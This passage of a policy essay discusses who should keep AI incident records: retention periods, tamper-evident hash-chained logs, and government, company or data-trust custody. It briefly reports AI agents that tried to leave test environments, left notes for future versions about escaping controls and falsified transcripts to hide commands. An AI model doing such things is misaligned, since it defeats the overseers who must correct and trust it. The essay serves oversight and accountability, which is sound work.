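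The log, the exact instructions, the alert rule, the engineer and the wholesaler's name have gone. A competitor saves itself the cost of discovering the fault, but doesn't get Larkfield's monitoring system. The recipient learns the conditions that produced the failure, which matter more for prevention than the details of the orders. Hiding Larkfield's name would achieve nothing, because the public version gives it:

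> On 3 March an AI agent that Larkfield was testing placed 14 real orders with a pharmacy wholesaler. Larkfield's monitoring raised an alert that night, but staff misread it. Larkfield learned of the mistake more than eight hours later, when the wholesaler phoned. The wholesaler cancelled 12 orders and delivered two. The agent saw six customers' addresses, and Larkfield told those customers on 5 March. In later tests, the agent tried to leave the practice system in 18 of 200 runs before Larkfield's changes and in none of 200 after them. Larkfield is withholding its alert rule until 1 September, when it will replace the monitor.

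Readers learn who was responsible, who was affected, how long the company took to notice and whether the repair seems to work, but not where the login was or how to set up the test. Someone who knows a little statistics can also work out that no failures in 200 independent runs is still compatible with a true failure rate of about 1.5 per cent. Readers learn from the last sentence what is missing, why, and for how long, so a journalist can ask for the rule in September.

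Organisations can write this sort of account about themselves, as METR (2026) did in August when it described two security near misses. In March, attackers stole a key to public AI models and ran up a large bill. In May, other attackers probed METR's systems and failed to get internal data through a connection that METR had exposed by mistake. Other organisations can learn from this account to look for forgotten connections, and attackers learn little from it.

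The public can't check the numbers in Larkfield's account. Someone with the full file has to do that, and the errors can be mundane. METR (2026) reviewed an Anthropic risk report from February with the help of non-public material and found that the company had counted a missing survey answer as a "no". METR agreed with the report's conclusion that the risk was very low, but judged the report's evidence inadequate to establish it.

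## Who should hold the records: government, company or independent trustee

A regulator can check a company's account of an incident only if the full log still exists when the regulator asks for it. So a legislature has to make sure somebody keeps the records before it decides who should hold them.

### How long to keep the logs

Developers have often discovered incidents long after they happened. Anthropic learned in August 2026 of a break-in that had happened in January. It had found three others in July by reviewing its own transcripts, as Brinsa points out in *AI Safety Promises Are Becoming Federal Evidence* (2026). If Anthropic had deleted its test transcripts after 30 days, it would have had nothing to review. Even a six-month retention requirement, the EU minimum for automatic logs from high-risk systems, would have let it delete the January transcript before anyone looked.

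In the US, California, New York and Illinois all require frontier developers to report certain incidents but don't specify what evidence they must keep (LaRoche, 2026, *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws*). Illinois also requires a yearly independent audit of the largest developers, but auditors can't examine logs that the company has deleted.

The EU is stricter about keeping documents than about keeping raw logs. Companies that sign its Code of Practice keep incident reports for at least five years and detailed records of their safety and risk management for at least ten, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. The European Commission also wants providers to track relevant information before an incident happens. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains that the early signs are often scattered or overwritten by the time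 a provider learns of an incident.

On 3 December 2026, Attorney General Todd Blanche issued a memo telling US federal prosecutors to consider whether a company's records "permit a reliable account" of what its staff and AI systems did. Robinson (2026), in *DOJ tells prosecutors to ask whether companies can reconstruct what their AI did*, explains that the memo singles out "zero data retention", in which the AI provider does not store a customer's prompts and the model's replies. Under the memo, prosecutors should ask whether that choice was reasonable given the risks and whether the company kept other evidence. The memo creates no new duty and applies only once a company is under investigation, but it gives a company's lawyers a reason, which they have not always had, to recommend keeping logs.

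Without a standing duty to keep records, officials have to demand preservation after an incident. Stan (2026) reports in *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack* that 15 state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI about the break-in, demanding that it preserve, among other things, any notes its agent had left "for future versions of itself" about escaping the company's controls. Such a letter stops later deletions but can't recover files already deleted in a routine clean-up.

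#### What to keep

Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers store by default every input and output of each part of an agent. This includes the instructions, the web pages it read, its written reasoning, the commands it issued and the output of any filter that checked them. Each entry needs a time, a session identifier and the exact version of the model. Developers should also record every change to the model or its surrounding software, so that an investigator can see whether an update caused the failure. When one of these items is absent, investigators may have to estimate it, as METR did with the timestamps missing from OpenAI's transcripts.

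Under the 2025 proposal, the retention period would vary. A developer would keep complete logs for an initial period and extend it if someone needed to investigate, or if the agent did riskier work, such as handling a user's money. In 2025, Anthropic stored customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years if it detected a breach of its usage policies. Extending the period after a warning works only if somebody notices the warning, and in most of the 2026 cases nobody did.

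#### Cost and privacy

Transcripts are cheap to store. Anthropic searched 481 million of them in August. If each were one megabyte, or roughly 170,000 words, they would fill 481 terabytes. At $20 per terabyte per month, a typical price for cloud storage, keeping them would cost about $115,000 a year. Transcripts ten times as long would cost just over $1 million a year, which a company with $500 million in revenue can afford. Full copies of the machines that the agents used would need far more space, so a rule might require those only for runs that set off an alert.

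Privacy is a better reason to delete records. In May 2025 a federal judge ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT output that it would otherwise have deleted, including output from conversations users had erased, because the *New York Times* wanted it as evidence in a copyright case. The general duty ended that September, but until then users could not rely on OpenAI to delete the conversations they had erased.

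That conflict mostly concerns customers. An agent in an internal test usually works with invented data, unless it breaks into a real system. A legislature could therefore require developers to keep test logs for several years and customers' logs for a much shorter time. Most of the worst known incidents of 2026 began in tests, so this rule would preserve much of the important evidence with little effect on users.

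### Making tampering detectable

A company that keeps its own logs could alter them before handing them over. The usual defence is a hash chain. A hash is a short code calculated from a piece of text, and it changes completely if anyone alters a single letter. The software calculates each log entry's hash from that entry and the previous entry's hash. If someone rewrites entry 50, its hash and every hash after it no longer match.

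The company could still rewrite entry 50 and then recalculate every later hash. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) therefore warns that when an operator runs its own log, others must still trust the operator. The company can fix this by regularly sending the latest hash to an outsider. The hash reveals nothing about the log's contents, but if the company rewrites the log, the new hash will differ from the one the outsider holds. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) describes a system that also encrypts each entry, so a company can show an investigator one event without revealing the rest.

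Neither technique reveals an event that nobody recorded. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, therefore wants auditors to check whether a log is complete by comparing it with a record that the agent does not write. In an invented example, a firm claims that a person approves every email its agent sends outside the company. The agent's own log isn't enough to verify this, so the auditor compares it with the mail server's list of deliveries and a separate list of approvals.

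The July break-in involved the same problem. METR found that agents had falsified transcripts to show different commands from the ones they had run. A hash chain would have preserved those false entries. Hugging Face's logs could help expose them because the agents' developer did not write those logs.

Permanent records also conflict with people's legal right to have their data erased. *NovaFabric* (2026) discusses ways to remove private text from a sealed log while letting others verify the rest. Preservation rules should allow such removals, provided the log shows where and why each one occurred.

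### Government as custodian

A government can compel every developer to submit records. It can also combine those records and order repairs. Stein and colleagues add that it can act as a neutral party and pay for the follow-up. No private body has all these advantages. The objection is that officials may withhold what they collect, and there is recent evidence of this.

#### Protect Democracy's lawsuit

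Around the start of August 2026, the White House finished a voluntary framework for examining advanced AI models before release. On 4 August, officials went through it with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and other companies but would not publish it, according to Forlini (2026). Protect Democracy, a US non-profit, requested the text three days later. On 1 September, it sued the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House science office, and the Commerce and Treasury departments under the Freedom of Information Act. Its *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026) asks the court to order expedited disclosure of the government's rules.

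The non-profit later narrowed its request to four things: the framework, the terms for companies joining a related clearinghouse called GOLD EAGLE, the identity of the "trusted partners" who get early access to models, and the legal authority for all this. On 30 October the government replied that it had found 30 records, totalling 60 pages, and would release none of them, even in part. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) sets out the government's grounds:

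| Record | Pages | Grounds for withholding |
|---|---|---|
| The framework, dated 31 July | 7 | National security (Exemption 1); another law forbids release (3); internal deliberation and privilege (5) |
| Draft executive order on AI security, dated 24 May | 7 | Internal deliberation and privilege (5) |
| 28 messages to AI companies about trusted partners | 46 | National security (1); another law forbids release (3); confidential commercial information (4) |

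The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the government refused to release the information despite a September agreement with Protect Democracy. The government said that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security". It also cited the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which shields threat information that companies share. Citing the Act is easier to understand for the lists of partners, which the government says it drew from companies' confidential customer lists, than for a framework the government issued itself. No court appears to have ruled on these grounds yet.

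None of the 30 records is an incident log or a test result, so the case doesn't show how officials would treat those. But people need to know an agency's rules before they can judge whether it handles the records properly. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, accepted that there may be good reasons to classify the benchmark, but saw "no good reason to hide how the program works", according to The Daily Signal's *SCOOP*. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) warned that secrecy would probably reduce public trust in the government. A law that made an agency the custodian would therefore need to include the access rules in its text, so that officials can't withhold them.

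#### A hidden medical database

Officials can also hide safety records without any national security motive. From the late 1990s, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) let some medical device manufacturers use "alternative summary reporting". For problems the agency considered well understood, a company could send a periodic spreadsheet instead of a separate report on each event. This saved work for both sides. FDA staff could read the spreadsheets, but the events did not appear individually in MAUDE, the public database where doctors and researchers looked for them.

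In March 2019 Kaiser Health News reported that at least 1.1 million incidents had gone into the FDA's non-public system since 2016. For surgical staplers, which close wounds inside the body, the public database listed 84 injuries or malfunctions in 2016, while nearly 10,000 malfunction reports went into the non-public one. A former head of the FDA told the reporters he had never heard of the programme. The agency ended it that year and released records of about 5.7 million incidents. It also proposed stricter rules for staplers within two months of the news report.

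A surgeon who checked MAUDE, the FDA's public database of device reports, before choosing a stapler would have been badly misled, even though the FDA had the missing reports. An AI agency with too few staff would also be tempted to let developers summarise familiar failures. It could do so safely if it published the number of events behind each summary.

#### Leaks and conflicts of interest

A single archive of every developer's weaknesses would also attract spies. In January 2024 hackers broke into a CISA system that held chemical plants' security plans and vulnerability assessments. CISA found no evidence that anyone had copied the data, but warned the plants that someone might have. CISA also holds protected critical infrastructure information under a strong legal promise of secrecy, but such a promise would not keep an intruder out of AI records.

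The government would have a conflict of interest in holding the records because it also buys AI systems and, under the framework, clears the partners who may use some models before release. In *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026), Protect Democracy, a litigant, accuses the administration of having retaliated against AI companies that limited how it could use their technology. Even a developer that doubts the accusation could worry about giving its worst test results to an important customer. Housing the archive in an agency that neither buys AI nor approves its release would reduce the conflict.

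### Companies as custodians

Leaving the records with the companies avoids creating a central archive and makes urgent searches faster. Anthropic found its first three break-ins within a day of starting to look, because its engineers knew where the transcripts were and how to read them. Some evidence is also hard to move. According to The Decoder, METR wants independent investigators to be able to run the models involved, interview staff, and search the training data for earlier signs of the behaviour. An outside archive can store transcripts, but it would be reckless to give it copies of several companies' most capable models.

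Companies leak too. In 2023 a hacker stole details of OpenAI's technology from an internal discussion forum. The company told its staff but not the public, and the *New York Times* revealed the theft more than a year later. But a leak from one company exposes only that company's records.

The main weakness of company custody is that the company benefits when evidence is missing or hard to get. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (Cen, Ismael and Zheng, 2026) examines how developers resist disclosure in lawsuits and finds that claimants with a good case often settle or lose because the decisive facts are inside proprietary models, logs and databases. Officials have more power than ordinary claimants but may still have to compel disclosure. California opened an investigation into OpenAI in September 2026 and then subpoenaed the company for more details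 about its models' security (Duball, *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*).

A company is also the first to decide which incidents count as reportable. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* notes that OpenAI did not report an incident involving RubyGems, a public code library for the Ruby programming language, and has not said whether it told the EU's AI Office about the Medicare breach in Australia. LawAI thinks uncertainty about the law's scope may partly explain this. When the law is unclear, a company can choose the narrower reading in good faith, and nobody outside the company has the log needed to challenge it.

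METR read OpenAI's transcripts only because OpenAI invited it, and another developer could refuse. Company custody would be much safer if developers had a legal duty to keep the logs, an outsider held hashes of them, and a regulator had the right to inspect them. The developer would still store the evidence but would no longer decide alone what happens to it.

### The idea of a data trust

A data trust would give decisions about the records to a trustee who neither builds AI nor governs the country. In an ordinary trust, an owner transfers property or rights to a trustee, who must use them only for the benefit of named people or for a stated purpose. A parent might leave a house to a trustee for a child. The trustee becomes the legal owner but may not live in the house or sell it cheaply to a friend. If the trustee does either, a court can order compensation and appoint a new trustee.

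Sylvie Delacroix and Neil Lawrence applied this idea to personal data in *Bottom-up Data Trusts* (2019). European law lets people demand a copy of their data or have it erased, but one person acting alone has little bargaining power against a large company. The paper proposes that many people pool these rights and let a trustee exercise them. The trustee would owe the members undivided loyalty. People could choose between trusts with different policies and switch if they wished. For example, one trust might share health data freely with researchers, while another might share almost nothing.

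The Open Data Institute, a British non-profit, used a looser definition, "a legal structure that provides independent stewardship of data". Between December 2018 and March 2019 it ran three pilots with the UK government. One covered images and sound recordings that could help detect illegal wildlife trade, one covered food waste, and one covered parking and heating data in the London borough of Greenwich. The organisations involved saw uses for an independent steward, but the pilots produced designs for trusts and did not set up a working one. Lawyers who advised the institute thought trust law was a poor fit, partly because English law does not generally treat data as property, and suggested contracts or a company instead. Delacroix and Lawrence answer that a trustee can hold the rights over data even if nobody can own the data.

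#### Why a contract is weaker

METR worked at OpenAI under a contract. The public was not a party to it, so it had no right to object to the terms. The parties to a contract can also agree to change it. The members of a shared database control it, and they can close it or vote to keep a paper unpublished.

Under a trust, a developer would hand over copies of its records, along with the right to use and disclose them for a fixed purpose, such as preventing AI accidents. The developer could not take them back if someone made a request for them that could embarrass it. The trustee would have to follow the purpose even when the developer objected, and would be personally answerable in court for favouring the developer. The strongest argument for a trust is that it gives the custodian a legal duty to people outside the arrangement, which neither a contract nor a shared database does.

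AI safety records don't fit Delacroix and Lawrence's design exactly. The members of their trust are the people the data describes. Here, companies would supply the records and the public would benefit. In English law, "the public" is too vague a group to be the beneficiary of a private trust, so this one would probably have to be charitable. In California, the attorney general supervises charitable trusts, so the official responsible for protecting the trust's independence would be the one who has subpoenaed OpenAI for details about its models. A legislature could avoid this by giving supervision to a court or a separate commissioner.

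### ASIAS: a working relative

US airlines have pooled sensitive safety data through an independent body since 2007. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started the programme, called Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS), with the industry. MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the government, collects and analyses the data. Its role is similar to NASA's in pilot reporting, but much of the data comes from airlines and their aircraft.

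An airline contributes recordings from its planes and reports from its crews. MITRE combines them with traffic and weather data and removes details that would identify the airline or the pilot. A board of government and industry representatives decides which questions the analysts study. Their findings go to a joint safety team, which agrees on fixes and uses the same data to check whether they worked. An airline can compare itself with the industry average but cannot see a rival's data. The participants agree not to use the data for punishment, and a 2012 law exempts the airlines' voluntary safety data from disclosure under freedom of information requests.

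In 2021 the Transportation Department's inspector general reported that the data-sharing programme covered 41 airlines and 99 per cent of US commercial airline flights. That is strong evidence that competitors will share embarrassing data with a custodian they trust, even without a legal duty. But airlines had already spent years building internal reporting schemes with the FAA, and each gains when a rival avoids a crash, because fear of flying hurts them all.

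ASIAS depends on agreements, and an airline can leave. It is not a legal trust, and MITRE owes passengers no trustee's duty. Outsiders have no general right to study the airlines' data, and the inspector general found in 2013 that many of the FAA's own inspectors had little access to the results.

Pooling data doesn't guarantee that anyone will act on it. In January 2025 an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. Using data that aviation authorities already had, the National Transportation Safety Board then counted 15,214 times between October 2021 and December 2024 when a helicopter and a commercial plane near the airport came within a nautical mile of each other horizontally and 400 feet vertically. A trustee of AI records would need a duty to search for such patterns, and someone with the power to order a fix would need a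 duty to respond to its warnings.

### How an AI records trust might handle a request

Nobody seems to have published a detailed plan for putting AI incident records in a legal trust. SAFE comes closest, since its draft calls for governance independent of any single vendor, but its members would have contractual duties to one another and no duty to the public.

Suppose six developers have deposited records of 412 near misses with a trust. A university researcher wants to know whether agents are more likely to try to leave a test environment when their task is impossible. The trust's staff check that her research question is genuine and that her university will discipline her if she breaks the rules. They then send her request to an access committee made up of an engineer, a security specialist, a statistician, a privacy lawyer and a member of the public. The trustees appoint the committee,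 and no member may work for a developer.

The developers get 15 working days to object, but they must identify a passage and explain the harm. One of them says that nine transcripts reveal how it trains its models. The committee agrees about four and blacks out the relevant lines. It rejects the objection to the other five, which contain only the agent's commands and the test's error messages. It then decides as follows:

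| What she requests | What the committee decides | Why |
|---|---|---|
| A coded list of all 412 near misses | She may download it, with months in place of exact dates | The codes show what each agent tried and which control stopped it, but not how to repeat it |
| The number of test runs for each type of task, including uneventful ones | She may use the figures on the trust's own computers | She needs them to calculate rates, but they show how much testing each developer does |
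| Sixty full transcripts | She may read 52 on the trust's computers now, and the rest after repair or in 90 days | Eight describe weaknesses that still work |
| The developers' names | Refused; she gets a letter for each company | She can compare companies without knowing which is which |

The count of uneventful runs matters most, because a trust that collected only near misses could not calculate how often they occur. There were 90 near misses in 30,000 tests on impossible tasks, and 60 in 200,000 tests on difficult but possible ones. The rates are 0.3 per cent and 0.03 per cent, a tenfold difference, although the near-miss counts alone suggest a modest one.

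She disagrees with the 90-day delay and appeals to an independent adjudicator. A developer could appeal in the same way against a decision to release an item, which would stay closed until the adjudicator ruled. After that, either of them could sue the trust for breaking its own rules. The trust deed would have to explicitly give researchers the right to sue, because members of the public usually can't sue to enforce a charitable trust.

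Before a researcher publishes a paper, the trust has 30 days to check it for private data and working attacks. The trust can remove those, but it has no power over her conclusions. Letters replace the developers' names, but with only six developers, a reader might still guess which company a letter stands for. The researcher therefore also signs a promise not to try to identify them.

### What could go wrong with a trust

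#### Money

A trust funded by donations from developers would depend on the companies whose records it might expose. Stein and colleagues warn that industry-funded monitoring can be of low quality unless the incentives are carefully designed. An annual government grant would make the trust depend on ministers instead, who could cut the grant after an unwelcome finding. New York already charges large developers for the running costs of its new AI office. A similar compulsory levy, with the amount fixed several years ahead, would give both companies and ministers less leverage over the trust.

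#### Compulsion

Although trust law can bind a trustee, it can't require developers to deposit their records. The companies with the most damaging records would have the strongest reason to stay out. Airlines voluntarily joined ASIAS, the US program for sharing aviation safety data, but six competing AI developers may not do the same, and if even one refused, a large share of the evidence would be missing.

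A legislature could require companies to deposit their records with the trust, or it could make deposit a condition of legal protection. American hospitals get a similar privilege for analyses that they send to a patient safety organisation. Under the second approach, a company that wanted to keep its root-cause analysis out of court would have to give it to the trust. A legal requirement would work better for logs than for candid analyses. Both approaches need inspectors who can compare the deposits with the company's own logs.

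#### Court orders

A court can order a trustee to hand over records it promised to keep secret. Boston College recorded interviews with former paramilitaries from Northern Ireland and promised not to release them while the interviewees were alive. In 2011 the US government demanded recordings on behalf of British police investigating a murder. The college and its researchers fought the demand, and an appeals court reduced the number of interviews the college had to hand over from 85 to 11.

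Developers would expect the same to happen to an AI trust. A statute could require courts to seek original logs from the developer, and to seek the trust's copies only if the developer had lost or altered its own. Injured people would then have the same evidence as before, plus a second copy if the first disappeared. Analyses that exist only in the trust are harder to protect, because they would need a privilege, which only a legislature or the courts can create.

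#### Capture

Trustees could gradually adopt the views of the companies they deal with every day, since those companies employ most of the experts and supply all the records. In 2018, Sidewalk Labs, a sister company of Google, proposed a trust to control the data from a sensor-filled district it wanted to build in Toronto. Critics suspected the trust would have this problem and objected that the company was designing its own overseer. The company abandoned the project in 2020, before anyone could test the trust.

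A legislature could write the deed for an AI trust and have an independent panel choose the trustees. Each trustee could serve a single long term and be barred from working for a depositor for some years afterwards. Developers could advise on technical questions but would not vote. These rules would limit obvious conflicts of interest, but a trustee could still come to share a company's view of which details are too dangerous to release. The trust should therefore publish every refusal to release records, with the reason and the name of the company that objected, so that outsiders can see whether one developer wins more often than the rest.
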